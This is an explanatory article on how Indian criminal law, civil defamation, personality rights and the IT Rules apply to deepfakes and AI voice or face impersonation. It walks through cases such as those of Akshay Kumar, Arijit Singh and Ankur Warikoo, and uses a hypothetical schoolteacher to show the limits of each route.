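# How Indian courts and statutes handle deepfake defamation and synthetic impersonation

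## What is synthetic impersonation, and which Indian laws can reach it?

Synthetic impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to pass off a fabricated face, voice or message as a real person's, whether or not it harms that person's reputation. Its best-known product is the deepfake, which is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. India's Parliament has passed no statute aimed at deepfakes, so people depicted in them rely on older law. They can use defamation law, general criminal offences, or personality rights, which judges have developed case by case to give people a right over their own name and likeness. They can also invoke the duties that the central government's IT Rules place on platforms carrying other people's posts.

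Verma (2026), in *Borrowed Clothes*, writes that in almost any week of 2026 a film star, a cricketer or a television personality was in the Delhi High Court complaining that someone online was using their face. Celebrity cases have therefore shaped most of the law on synthetic impersonation, which does not always suit other people.

### What people fake

Chaurasia (2026), in *Rethinking Personality Rights In Age Of Non-Commercial Deepfakes*, gives the hypothetical examples of a video that shows a person endorsing an unfamiliar product, giving a speech they never gave or taking part in an intimate act. Court cases have also involved cloned voices and AI-made films.

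Nearly all of them appear in the Bombay High Court's *Akshay Hari Om Bhatia v. John Doe and Ors* (2025), a suit by the film actor known as Akshay Kumar. ("John Doe", or in India often "Ashok Kumar", is a placeholder for an unidentified defendant.) The most alarming item was a clip in which Kumar appeared to make inflammatory remarks about religious communities. A fabricated teaser trailer also cast him as Maharishi Valmiki, a saint revered by the Valmiki community. Kumar publicly disowned the teaser on 23 September 2025, but according to his lawyer it had already caused harm, and people protested in the city of Jalandhar. Justice Arif Doctor found the fakes almost impossible to tell from real footage and was concerned about the safety of Kumar's family, public order and Kumar's reputation. Politicians are also targets. *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality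 Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported an October order against deepfakes of Ranaut and quotations falsely attributed to her.

A fake sexual image is an indignity to the person shown even when viewers know it is fake, and viewers who believe it is real may also think less of that person. Kumar's suit listed seven Facebook links to obscene pictures of him, and in November 2026 the Delhi High Court restrained sexually explicit AI content showing the actor Kriti Sanon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi High Court Protects Kriti Sanon's Personality Rights* (2026). Defamation law applies most clearly when viewers believe the image is real, so privacy and obscenity law have to cover the other cases.

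Viewers of a fake endorsement often lose more than the person impersonated. In *Ankur Warikoo & Anr. v. John Doe & Ors* (Delhi High Court, 2025), the finance educator Ankur Warikoo sued over videos in which his likeness boasted that a share he had tipped had risen from ₹235 to ₹420 and invited viewers to join a WhatsApp group for the next tip. According to his suit, people who joined put money into unfamiliar apps and often could not withdraw it. Warikoo does not give buy-or-sell tips. The videos hurt his standing, but his lawyers pleaded personality rights, trade mark infringement and passing off (presenting one's goods or services as someone else's) rather than defamation.

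A cloned voice can cause harm without being used to say anything false about a person. In the Bombay High Court's *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP and Ors* (2024), one of India's most popular playback singers complained that someone had loaded 456 of his songs into an AI platform so that any user could convert speech or music into his voice. Justice R.I. Chagla was concerned mainly with the danger to Singh's career and livelihood. Outside entertainment, cloned voices are used for fraud. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says a convincing clone takes a few seconds of audio and warns of scammers who imitate a friend or relative to ask for money. The victim of such a scam is the person who sends the money, and the person imitated may never learn of it.

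The AI film is the oddest of the five because its makers may be open about what it is. *Akira Desai alias Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* (2026), in the Delhi High Court, concerned an hour-long AI romance on YouTube that used Akira Nandan as its lead. Nandan is a 21-year-old student whose father is a Telugu film star and the deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. The uploaders advertised the film as the "World's First Global AI Movie", and the Telugu version had about 1.1 million views by the time of the case. He objected that it made people think he had agreed to take part and put him in romantic scenes he had never played.

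Whether each of these counts as criminal defamation depends on whether it makes an "imputation" about the person. Section 356 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), which replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024, defines the offence. According to the text in devgan.in's *BNS Section 356*, a person defames another by publishing an imputation about them while intending, knowing or having reason to believe that it will harm their reputation. The imputation can be made through speech, writing or "visible representations", so a video can be defamatory. An invented communal rant is an imputation, but using Arijit Singh's voice on a song he never recorded usually is not, even if he loses income.

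An anonymous account might post a fabricated video in which a Bhopal schoolteacher with no public profile appears to admit taking bribes. The imputation is plain, so defamation law fits her much better than it fits Singh, but personality rights fit her worse. Justice Chagla required a claimant to show that they are a celebrity, that the public can identify them from the defendant's use, and that the use is for commercial gain. The teacher can show that people recognise her, but probably not the other two. In the Akira Nandan case, Justice Tushar Rao Gedela required only a "noticeable presence" in the entertainment industry, a lower bar that the teacher still falls well short of.

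### Courts, suits and complaints

India has a single hierarchy of courts. The Supreme Court's rulings bind every other court. Below it are the High Courts, each covering one or more states, and below them the district courts and magistrates. A High Court's ruling binds the lower courts in its own territory but is only persuasive elsewhere, so a Bombay High Court judgment does not bind a judge in Bhopal, who is bound by the High Court of Madhya Pradesh.

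A few High Courts, including Delhi and Bombay, also hear some civil suits from the start, so celebrities can go straight to them, while the teacher would normally begin in a district court. In those High Courts a single judge hears the suit, as Justices Doctor, Chagla and Gedela each did. A division bench, usually of two judges, hears any appeal, and the Supreme Court may take the case after that.

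For the victim, whether a case is civil or criminal matters more than the rank of the court. In a civil suit, the injured person, the plaintiff, sues for money or for an order to stop. A criminal case is meant to punish, and it commonly starts with a report to the police. Defamation is unusual because it can be both a civil and a criminal matter, and because the police cannot start the prosecution themselves. Under the new code of criminal procedure, a court may take up the offence only on a complaint by a person aggrieved by it, with exceptions for children and others who cannot complain for themselves (Indian Kanoon, *Section 222 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023*, 2023). The court may impose up to two years' simple imprisonment, a fine, or both, or community service, according to the penalty clause as reproduced by Vakilsearch, a legal-services company.

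Most Indian court decisions on deepfakes are provisional. A suit can take years, so plaintiffs ask at the outset for an interim injunction, a temporary order that holds until the judge decides the case or changes the order. The judge looks for three things: an arguable case on the papers, a balance of convenience in the plaintiff's favour (refusing the order would do more harm than granting it), and harm that money could not repair. If a warning would let the defendant do further damage, the judge may act ex parte, before hearing the other side. Justice Doctor did so for Kumar on that ground.

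The drawback of that speed is that judges are building a body of law largely from hearings at which the accused uploader was absent. In the Akira Nandan case, lawyers for Google and Meta were in court and promised to comply, but nobody spoke for the studio that made the film, and Justice Gedela described his observations as "only prima facie", a first impression. He relied in part on an ex parte interim order that another single judge of the same court had made a month earlier for the actor R. Madhavan. Kumar's lawyer cited seven earlier celebrity cases. A judge who hears a full defence could still reach a different conclusion.

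Some cases do reach a final decree, which settles the dispute between the parties, subject to appeal. Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*, reports that the news anchor Rajat Sharma obtained a permanent restraint against various video channels and individuals.

### Free speech against privacy

All these cases involve two rights in the Constitution of India's *Fundamental Rights* chapter. Article 19(1)(a) gives citizens freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows reasonable restrictions on that freedom by law, but only on a closed list of grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, national security, good relations with other countries, public order, decency and morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to crime.

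Article 19(2) of the Constitution lists defamation among the grounds for restricting speech, but not falsehood or impersonation. A law that punishes a deepfaked bribery confession therefore has a clear constitutional basis, but the government would have to justify a ban on all unauthorised deepfakes, including harmless ones, on grounds of decency, public order or another listed ground.

The counterweight is Article 21, which forbids depriving a person of "life or personal liberty" except by a procedure established by law. The article does not mention privacy, but the Supreme Court read a "right to be let alone" into it in *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), a ruling that Justice Chagla quoted at length in Arijit Singh's case. The Supreme Court said that privacy protects people from the government and also lets them claim damages from anyone who invades it, for example by using their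 name or likeness without consent, for advertising or any other purpose. Nothing in that passage requires the person to be famous, so it is more promising for the schoolteacher than most of the celebrity orders.

Neither right automatically overrides the other. In a 2010 case about dolls that imitated the singer Daler Mehndi, Justice S. Ravindra Bhat of the Delhi High Court warned that giving too much weight to famous people's rights could chill free speech. He wrote that caricature and parody are not in themselves commercial exploitation, and that a person who feels defamed by them can sue for libel or slander. Justice Gedela quoted the warning in the 2026 order to take down the AI film.

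### Four routes

| Route | Who starts it | Against whom | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | The victim, for defamation; for many other offences, anyone who reports it to the police | Whoever made or posted the fake | A fine or prison; for defamation, also community service |
| Defamation suit | The person whose reputation suffered | Whoever published the fake | Damages; an order to stop |
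| Personality-rights suit | The person imitated, so far mostly celebrities | Unknown uploaders, sellers, AI tool makers, platforms | Removal; a ban on further use; the uploader's details |
| Complaint to the platform | The person imitated, or another user | The platform's grievance officer, then a government-appointed appeal committee | Removal of the post |

A complaint to the platform is the cheapest of these, and since February 2026 the IT Rules have dealt expressly with realistic AI-made content. Warikoo's account to the court shows how this route could fail before then. He reported fake videos through Meta's reporting tool, went to the cyber police in December 2024 and complained to Meta's grievance officer nine days later. The police closed the file the following April without giving reasons. The Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears appeals against platforms' decisions, called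 his appeal premature because the grievance officer had not made a specific decision he could appeal. One video drew almost 66,000 views and stayed up for more than five months. An identical copy was still online when he sued, and in May 2025 Justice Amit Bansal gave Meta 36 hours to remove it along with ten other posts.

The legal routes overlap, and a plaintiff with good lawyers can choose among them. In 2026 the industrialist Sanjiv Goenka went to the Delhi High Court over AI-generated posts and reels that he considered defamatory and disparaging. According to the law firm KS&K, he asked the court to protect his personality rights. The teacher has fewer options. She can complain to the platform the same evening. She can also take a defamation complaint to a magistrate or file a suit, but for either she will eventually need to know who posted the video.

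Celebrities have the same difficulty and respond by suing placeholder defendants and platforms. In *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), a Delhi High Court case, the cricketer named nineteen defendants: the placeholder Ashok Kumar, eight social-media accounts, four sellers, Amazon, Flipkart, Meta, X and two arms of the central government. The court file lists Meta's Gurgaon office as the address for the seven accounts on Facebook and Instagram.

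## When is a deepfake a crime in India?

India has no specific deepfake offence, so prosecutors have to use crimes that Parliament defined for other conduct, such as libel, fraud, forgery or obscenity. Most deepfakes lack an element of most of these crimes. Defamation is a crime, but impersonation and deception usually become crimes only when they amount to cheating, and the main obscenity offences do not depend on consent. Official guidance can oversimplify this position. The National e-Governance Division, a central government body, describes deepfakes as illegal when people use them "to defame, impersonate, deceive, or depict sexual content without consent".

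### Criminal defamation

Section 356 of the BNS repeats sections 499 and 500 of the Penal Code almost word for word, but adds community service as a possible sentence. The prosecution has to prove both the imputation and that the accused meant to harm the person's reputation or had reason to expect that harm.

*The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2023) includes an old example that comes close to describing a deepfake. A draws a picture of Z running away with B's watch, wanting people to believe that Z stole it. This is defamation unless an exception applies, and the same is true if A makes the picture with an image generator.

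Legally, an imputation harms a person's reputation only if it lowers, in the estimation of others, their moral or intellectual character, their standing in their caste or occupation, or their credit, or if it makes others believe that their body is in a disgraceful state. A fake that nobody believes will therefore seldom qualify. The dead can also be defamed, if the imputation would have harmed them when alive and its author intends to hurt their relatives.

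The schoolteacher in Bhopal, shown in a fabricated video admitting to bribes, has a strong case against whoever made it. The maker knows the confession is false and will harm her reputation as a teacher, so his state of mind is hardly in dispute. He must also have published the video, which Indian courts generally take to mean communicating it to someone other than the victim. If he sends it only to her and threatens to release it unless she does what he wants, the better charge is criminal intimidation under section 351, which covers threats to reputation. The maximum sentence is two years, or seven if he threatens to impute unchastity to a woman, and hiding his identity can add up to two more.

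People who only forward the video probably underestimate their legal risk. Section 356 has no separate rule for them, and forwarding is a way of publishing. The mental element concerns harm to reputation, whether or not the sender knows the video is false. A parent who believes the clip and posts it to the class WhatsApp group knows it will damage the teacher's reputation, so he needs one of the section's ten exceptions to avoid liability.

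The first exception, for true imputations published for the public good, does not apply because the video is false. The ninth protects an imputation made in good faith to protect someone's interests or the public good, and the tenth protects a caution given in good faith for the benefit of the person warned. Both seem to cover a worried parent who forwards the video. But under the BNS, nothing done "without due care and attention" counts as done in good faith. A magistrate would have to decide whether watching a convincing clip once and passing it on is careful enough. As fakes improve, the parent's mistake becomes more understandable, but forwarding a clip in haste becomes harder to excuse as more people learn about deepfakes. Someone who forwards the same clip with the message "this is fake, please ignore it" makes no imputation against the person shown.

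The exceptions to criminal defamation are unlikely to help the maker of a deepfake. Several protect opinions on a public servant's conduct, a public question, a decided case or a performance. A fabricated video presents a false fact, and the conduct its maker might claim to be commenting on never happened. The sixth exception protects criticism of a performance that "its author has submitted to the judgment of the public", which an actor has not done with a scene that software invented. Satire is a harder problem because its audience may not take it as fact, and courts have a separate body of case law on it.

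### The complaint to a magistrate

Indian police may investigate cognizable offences without a court's permission, but they need permission to investigate non-cognizable ones, such as defamation. If the teacher reports only defamation, the officer should note the report and send her to a magistrate.

The *Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (BNSS), the code of criminal procedure that took effect alongside the BNS, sets out the next steps. She files a complaint, and the magistrate examines her and any witnesses on oath. The magistrate must also give the accused a chance to be heard before taking up the case, which the old code did not require. The magistrate can hold an inquiry or direct a police officer to investigate before deciding whether to summon the accused.

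This procedure suits a quarrel between neighbours or a complaint against a newspaper, where the complainant knows whom to accuse. The hearing requirement is awkward when the complainant has only an account name. The police are best placed to trace the account, but the teacher cannot get them to investigate by reporting defamation alone.

Ministers have an easier path. Section 222 of the BNSS keeps a provision of the old code, reproduced by Bar and Bench, that lets a public prosecutor complain directly to a sessions court when someone defames a minister or other public servant over their official conduct. The provision might also cover a teacher at a government school, but the prosecutor needs the government's sanction, and the teacher would have to persuade officials to take an interest in her case.

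### The challenge to the offence

Politicians have tried to abolish criminal defamation through the courts. In 2014 Subramanian Swamy accused Jayalalithaa, then chief minister of Tamil Nadu, of corruption, and the state government brought defamation cases against him. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Judgment in Plain English*, he asked the Supreme Court to strike down the offence, and Rahul Gandhi and Arvind Kejriwal joined him. One of their main arguments was that defamation is a private wrong, which a civil court can remedy without the threat of prison.

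On 13 May 2016, in *Subramanian Swamy v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India rejected a challenge to criminal defamation. It held that reputation is part of the right to life under Article 21 and that the offence is a reasonable restriction on speech. It also held that the police cannot register a case of criminal defamation, because the procedure code requires a complaint to a court. Police have not always followed this rule in deepfake cases.

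The Law Commission of India's report *The Law on Criminal Defamation* (2024) also recommended keeping the offence, a month after Parliament re-enacted it in the BNS.

On 22 September 2025 Supreme Court Justice M.M. Sundresh said of criminal defamation, "I think time has come to decriminalise all this", according to LiveLaw's *Time Has Come To Decriminalise Defamation* (2025). He and Justice Satish Chandra Sharma were hearing a petition from the trust that runs the news site The Wire and from the site's deputy editor, after a former university professor filed a defamation complaint over an article. Greater Kashmir's *Time has come to decriminalise defamation* (2025) reported that the bench halted the trial, and the site's lawyer noted that a pending petition by Rahul Gandhi raised the same issue.

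A remark from the bench does not change the law. Two judges cannot overrule an earlier decision by two others, so the 2016 ruling stands until a larger bench or Parliament intervenes. Police in Maharashtra were still citing section 356 in July 2026. The remark also came in a case about journalism, where the threat of prison can deter honest reporting. That argument is hard to apply to someone who fabricates a confession, yet abolishing the offence outright would also remove the charge that best fits the teacher's video.

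### The offences police prefer

Under the BNSS, a case that includes one cognizable offence is cognizable as a whole. Police therefore have good reason to find another offence in the facts, and the first information report (FIR) that opens an investigation often lists half a dozen. Ministers cite the same provisions in Parliament. A November 2024 answer in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024), listed the IT Act offences in the table below, and a government reply reported by Outlook Money added two BNS offences, public mischief and organised crime.

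The BNS entries follow the text in the Bureau of Police Research & Development's *Handbook on the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*, a guide for police and lawyers. The other entries follow *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000). A lakh is 100,000. Police can investigate nearly all of these offences without a magistrate's order.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum on first conviction |
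|---|---|---|
| Cheating by personation (BNS s. 319) | The accused cheated someone by posing as another person or by presenting one person as another | 5 years, a fine, or both |
| Forgery to harm reputation (BNS s. 336(4)) | The accused forged an electronic record to harm a reputation, or knew that someone was likely to use it that way | 3 years and a fine |
| Public mischief (BNS s. 353) | The accused spread false information likely to alarm people into crimes against the state or public peace, or to set communities against each other | 3 years, a fine, or both |
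| Identity theft (IT Act s. 66C) | The accused fraudulently or dishonestly used another person's electronic signature, password or other "unique identification feature" | 3 years and ₹1 lakh |
| Cheating by personation using a computer (IT Act s. 66D) | As for section 319, by means of a communication device or computer | 3 years and ₹1 lakh |
| Violation of privacy (IT Act s. 66E) | The accused captured, published or transmitted an image of a person's private area without consent, in circumstances violating privacy | 3 years, ₹2 lakh, or both |
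| Obscenity (IT Act s. 67) | The accused published or transmitted lascivious material that tends to deprave and corrupt its audience | 3 years and ₹5 lakh |
| Sexually explicit material (IT Act s. 67A) | The accused published or transmitted material showing a sexually explicit act or conduct | 5 years and ₹10 lakh |

Section 111 of the BNS, which covers organised crime, has far heavier penalties, but it applies to members of a syndicate with a record of earlier charge sheets. It may therefore fit a scam ring, but rarely a lone uploader.

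Cheating is the easiest of these to apply to a deepfake that takes people's money. A person cheats by deceiving someone into handing over property, or into doing something that they would not otherwise have done and that harms them in body, mind, reputation or property. In September 2026 a Tamil Nadu police cyber crime unit opened a case over a deepfake of the chief minister, C. Vijay Joseph, offering people financial assistance. People had allegedly used the video to cheat the public, according to webindia123's *CBCID books case over AI deepfake video impersonating Tamil Nadu CM Vijay* (2026). If viewers paid to claim the money, section 319 of the BNS covers the scheme. It would apply even if the official in the video did not exist, since the offence includes impersonating an imaginary person.

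The harm has to fall on the person deceived, so the person whose face or voice the fraudster used is legally closer to a witness than a victim. Section 319 allows up to five years in prison, and section 318(4) allows up to seven when the cheat obtains property. Oddly, section 66D, which Parliament wrote for the same kind of cheating done through a computer, allows only three. Police can cite all three sections together.

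Public mischief under section 353 expressly includes false information that creates hatred between religious groups, so the communal remarks falsely attributed to Akshay Kumar are the clearest example. People who forward a fake are better protected here than under defamation law. They commit no offence if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true and passed it on in good faith, without meaning to stir up trouble. The bribery video would not normally count as public mischief, because it harms the teacher without disturbing the public peace.

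### Is a deepfake a "false electronic record"?

For the teacher, a charge of forgery to harm reputation has advantages over defamation, since it allows a year more in prison and police can act on it at once. But it requires a false electronic record as defined in section 335 of the BNS, and that definition is mainly about who made or altered the record. A recording can therefore fall outside the definition even if everything in it is false.

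The first limb applies when a person makes or transmits a record intending people to believe that it came from, or was authorised by, someone who he knows had nothing to do with it. This covers a cloned voice note that appears to come from the teacher's own phone, or a fake "selfie" confession. It is much harder to argue that the limb applies if the clip looks as though a parent filmed her secretly, because viewers are meant to believe that someone else made the recording. The maker has then lied about what she did, while the first limb covers lies about where a record came from.

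The second limb covers a person who alters an existing electronic record in a material part without lawful authority. Editing genuine footage of a speech or swapping a face into someone else's video easily fits that description. A clip generated entirely by software has no original to alter, so a clumsy edit of a real speech may be easier to prosecute as forgery than a wholly synthetic video that fools more people.

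Both limbs also require the person to act "dishonestly or fraudulently". Dishonesty in the BNS means intending a wrongful gain or loss of property, and a spiteful ex-colleague may intend neither. Fraud is wider. In *Dr Vimla v. Delhi Administration*, from the early 1960s, the Supreme Court said that fraud involves deceit and injury, and that the injury can be to body, mind or reputation. But the court meant injury to the person deceived, whereas the teacher's video deceives its viewers and injures her. The court acquitted a woman who had signed her young daughter's name on car insurance papers, because the insurer had lost nothing.

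Prosecutors can reasonably reply that Parliament created a separate offence for forgery intended to harm a reputation, and that it would cover almost nobody if the forger also had to injure the people he deceived. That argument should often succeed when the footage is altered. When the footage is fully synthetic, the prosecution must win on both fraud and authorship, so defamation remains the safer charge.

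Under section 340, someone who shares a forged clip can face the same punishment as the forger, but only if they fraudulently or dishonestly use it as genuine and know, or have reason to believe, that it is forged. A parent who forwards the clip to a WhatsApp group without fraudulent or dishonest intent does not meet that test, but might still be liable for defamation under section 356.

The BNS definition of "counterfeit" would fit many deepfakes. A person counterfeits by making one thing resemble another, intending to deceive or knowing that deception is likely, and a court presumes that intent or knowledge if the resemblance could fool someone. But the definition applies only to offences that use the word, such as those on coins, seals and property marks.

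### Faces, bodies and obscenity

The wording of section 66C, on identity theft, raises a similar doubt. The section lists electronic signatures and passwords before "any other unique identification feature". A court could read that last phrase as covering only credentials that people use to prove who they are. But people now unlock phones with their faces, so a face can be a credential too. Even on that reading, the prosecution must show dishonesty or fraud, and a deepfake that merely shows a face does not use it to log in to anything.

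Section 66E may not cover fake nudes, though it seems the obvious offence. It protects images of a person's "private area", and Parliament had hidden cameras in mind. The section defines circumstances violating privacy by a person's reasonable expectation of being able to undress unobserved, or of keeping that part of the body out of public view. An app that undresses a woman in a photograph invents a body for her. The defence can argue that the image does not show her private area because no camera captured it. That argument is ugly, but it could work because criminal courts read penal sections narrowly.

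Sections 67 and 67A avoid the problem because they concern the material and its effect on an audience. It does not matter whose body the image shows, whether anyone thinks it is real, or whether the person consented. The sections also apply to anyone who transmits the material, so a person who forwards a pornographic deepfake risks prosecution even if they had no part in making it. Milder fakes may fall outside these sections, since a fake that shows a woman in a bikini or kissing a stranger may ruin her standing at home without being obscene. Police may then turn to section 79 of the BNS, on insulting a woman's modesty, which allows up to three years in prison but requires proof that the accused intended the insult.

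Few offences cover a deepfake that involves no cheating, sex or money. The cheating offences in both statutes don't apply, nor do sections 66E, 67 and 67A, and public mischief applies only if the fake threatens public order or sets communities against each other. The teacher is left with defamation and a contestable forgery charge. The AI film with Akira Nandan in the lead, openly advertised as AI, would be difficult to prosecute, and so would an unauthorised song in Arijit Singh's voice that misled nobody into paying for it. People in Nandan's or Singh's position have to rely on the civil courts.

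### Prosecutions so far

Rashmika Mandanna's case was the first to make deepfakes a national issue. In November 2023 a video spread that put the actor's face on the body of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer, as she stepped into a lift. The video contained no nudity and advertised nothing. Delhi Police registered a case of forgery, forgery to harm reputation, identity theft and violation of privacy, and in January 2024 they arrested a man in Andhra Pradesh. They said he ran a fan page for Mandanna and wanted more followers.

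Some of those charges look stronger than others, and an arrest does not settle whether they would hold up in court. The maker altered an existing video, which helps the forgery charges. But followers are not obviously property, so prosecutors would need to show fraud. The privacy charge is the weakest because the body in the video was Patel's, and she had posted the original herself.

During the 2024 general election, someone edited a video of a speech by the home minister, Amit Shah, so that he appeared to promise an end to job and education quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Delhi Police arrested a Congress party social-media organiser that May. The clip needed no advanced AI, and the case did not depend on its use because none of the offences above mentions the technology. Both cases remain subject to the Penal Code because the BNS does not apply to acts committed before July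 2024.

Police moved much faster in 2026, at least for politicians. On 25 July the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, announced that Delhi police had registered a case that day over an AI-altered clip of him talking to reporters, according to Prokerala's *Piyush Goyal files police complaint over AI-generated deepfake video*. Maharashtra's cyber police then opened their own case after a social-media official of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) complained. The official said that one caption attributed remarks to Goyal about publicly hanging student protesters.

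*Maharashtra cyber police register FIR over AI-generated videos targeting PM Modi* (IANS, 2026) lists the charges as cheating, forgery, intentional insult, public mischief, defamation, computer personation and obscenity. Some of these are plausible. The forgery charge is helped by the fact that Goyal's clip altered genuine footage. Cheating requires a viewer who came to harm, and the report mentions none. Defamation should not have been included, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that police cannot register it, and the complainant was neither Goyal nor Modi. Police had not identified the people behind the accounts when they opened the case.

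Hyderabad police named the head of Meta's Indian business, along with social-media users, in a case over AI videos of Narendra Modi. Nair (2026) reported in *PM Modi AI Deepfake Row* that the investigation was at a preliminary stage. Separate rules in the IT Act determine whether a platform or its executives can be liable for users' posts.

Police stretched the category in another case that week. A video on the X account of Bhai Jagtap, a Congress politician, showed a supposed police officer resigning in protest at the government's treatment of students. IANS's *FIR registered over AI-generated video shared from Maha Congress leader's social media* (2026) reported that the police named no suspect, even though they knew whose account had carried the video. If the officer is fictional, no one's reputation is at stake except perhaps the police force's, and public mischief is the most likely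 offence.

In October police arrested a 24-year-old man from Haryana after their social media unit spotted an AI-made reel that appeared to show an officer harassing a journalist at a protest. He had allegedly presented the reel as "genuine CCTV footage", according to Hindustan Times' *Haryana man, 24, arrested for deepfake CCTV image of cop harassing journalist* (2026). That could help a forgery charge, because CCTV footage implies a particular source, the operator of the camera.

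Police acted especially quickly in November, after BJP president Nitin Nabin gave a speech in Chandigarh on a Sunday. On Monday a party delegation complained to Delhi police that someone had used AI to insert remarks about China, Pakistan and a fighter aircraft, and by Tuesday the cyber unit had opened a case, according to IANS's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026). Ankur Warikoo's complaint to the cyber police, by contrast, made no progress in about four months.

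A court can release a suspect if the police breach the rules on arrest. In November 2026 the actor Sonakshi Sinha complained to the police about morphed nude photographs of her on social media, and they arrested a man in Delhi. A Mumbai court released him after finding breaches of the BNSS, according to Hindustan Times' *Sonakshi Sinha files complaint over morphed photos* (2026). The BNSS restricts arrest for offences that carry up to seven years in prison, including every offence in the table above. Police must normally send the suspect a notice to appear and need specific reasons to arrest him instead. The man's release does not decide whether he committed an offence, and the police can continue investigating him.

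## Can the victim sue for defamation?

The schoolteacher in Bhopal can sue whoever made or shared the bribery video for damages and an order to take it down, without waiting for the police or a magistrate. India has no statute on civil defamation. Judges adopted it from English common law, and it differs from the offence in section 356 of the BNS in ways that mostly favour her. She need not show that the defendant meant to harm her reputation or had reason to expect harm, and she only has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities. But truth is a complete defence in a civil suit, whereas a person accused of the crime must also show that publication served the public good.

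### Truth, comment and privilege

The teacher has to show that the defendant published a statement to at least one other person, that people would understand it to refer to her, and that it would lower her in the estimation of ordinary, right-thinking people. The statement must also be false, but courts presume that it is unless the defendant proves it true.

Besides truth, the main defences are fair comment and privilege. Fair comment protects an honest opinion on a matter of public interest, so long as it rests on true facts. Privilege prevents anyone from suing a witness for defamation over what they say in court, even if the witness lied out of spite. It also protects a person who passes on information to someone with a proper interest in hearing it, but this weaker protection is lost if the person acted out of malice. A parent who sent the clip privately to the head of the school could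 probably claim it. Posting the clip to a group of two hundred parents would be much harder to defend.

The maker of a fake confession video cannot rely on fair comment, because the confession he would be commenting on never happened. He may still be able to plead truth, because he has to prove the accusation, not that the footage is real. Suppose a teacher did take bribes, and a parent who knew this faked a video of her confessing because he had no recording. If he can prove the bribes, he can argue that the video did not mislead viewers about her honesty.

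The journalist Sudhir Chaudhary sued in the Delhi High Court over AI videos that imitated his face and voice to attribute false statements to him. He listed more than 60 links and accounts. According to BananaIP's *Delhi HC Orders Takedown of Fake Videos of Journalist Sudhir Chaudhary*, the court found the videos clearly defamatory. Once Chaudhary shows that he never said the words, the uploaders have little defence.

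Saleem Iqbal Shervani, a former union minister, complained of two AI-generated videos. LiveLaw (2026) reported that the videos claimed he had used his "friend" Atiq Ahmed, an alleged gangster who has since died, to crush a strike at his factory. The use of AI has no bearing on whether those events took place, so a defendant could in principle defend the accusation as true at trial with witnesses and documents, as a newspaper would.

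### Would viewers believe it?

When an image shows a plainly invented event, the dispute is over what viewers would take it to mean. Raghav Chadha, a member of the upper house of Parliament, left the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) for the BJP in April 2026, and AI-made mockery followed. Bar and Bench's *Raghav Chadha personality rights* described pictures of the prime minister showering him with money while he wore a saree. Viewers were unlikely to think this had happened, but his lawyers argued that the pictures accused him of selling himself, a factual charge that a cartoon can convey as well as a photograph.

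In *Raghav Chadha v. Ashok Kumar* (2026), Justice Subramonium Prasad of the Delhi High Court held that a public figure has to meet a higher standard in defamation and that most of the material before him was satire about a political decision. He ordered the platforms to remove six of the 52 items.

Four months later Justice Manoj Jain of the same court took a sterner view of posts about Rekha Gupta, Delhi's chief minister. The AAP had posted AI-made images of her as a liquor vendor, hawker and delivery agent, along with a matching mock government scheme. webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026) quoted the judge's view that the visuals were a "near-perfect imitation". He thought they could give the impression that she sold liquor herself. His reported reasons rely heavily on the images' realism. The images may well have been lifelike, but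 a lifelike picture can still show something that no sensible voter would believe of a chief minister.

A claimant does not always need to show that viewers were fooled. English judges in the nineteenth century defined a libel as a publication that exposes a person to hatred, contempt or ridicule, and Indian lawyers still cite that definition. A deepfake can expose someone to ridicule even when the audience knows it is fake. This makes the civil wrong somewhat wider than the criminal offence, which requires harm to a person's character, credit or standing in the eyes of others. Because the wider definition could also restrict humour, judges are cautious about treating ridicule of politicians as defamatory.

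Publication is easy to prove, but the person responsible is hard to identify. Anyone who reposts a libel publishes it again, and believing it is no defence in a civil court. In Shervani's case, Justice Tushar Rao Gedela restrained both a man who described himself as a journalist and a second man who had republished the videos. The original maker may be known only by a username, so plaintiffs ask the court to make platforms identify the account, as Justice Prasad did for the six items he ordered taken down.

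Harm is usually the easiest part of the case because courts presume that a libel causes some damage. The teacher need not show that a parent withdrew a child from her class, though such evidence would affect how much money she gets. A film star who disowns a fake to millions of followers within the hour may have suffered little, but the teacher has no such audience, and the people who saw the clip may never see her denial.

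Companies can also sue. The owner of the Taj hotels obtained an order against an AI-generated video about its Taj Lake Palace in Udaipur, according to Supreme Today's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown of AI-Generated Defamatory Video Against Taj Hotels*. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Delhi High Court Grants Injunction Against Defamatory and AI-Generated Disparagement* (2026) describes a dispute between rival coaching companies over similar material. The court issued an order, without hearing the defendants, that protected one company's trademarks and the identity of an underage student.

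### Stopping a video before trial

Most plaintiffs care chiefly about the interim injunction, because damages awarded years later do little about a video that is spreading now. The ordinary test for an interim injunction is easy for them to meet. Almost any damaging statement gives them an arguable case, the balance of convenience favours them because removing a post does the uploader little harm, and a lost reputation is a standard example of harm that money cannot repair.

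English judges long ago decided that this was too easy a way to stop speech. In *Bonnard v. Perryman* (1891), the Court of Appeal reasoned that publishing a true accusation is not a wrong and is often a public service. Until the accusation is clearly false, it is not clear that the publisher has violated anyone's right. A judge should therefore refuse to silence a defendant who says he will prove the truth at trial, unless that defence is bound to fail. A later English decision applied the same rule to defendants who plead fair comment.

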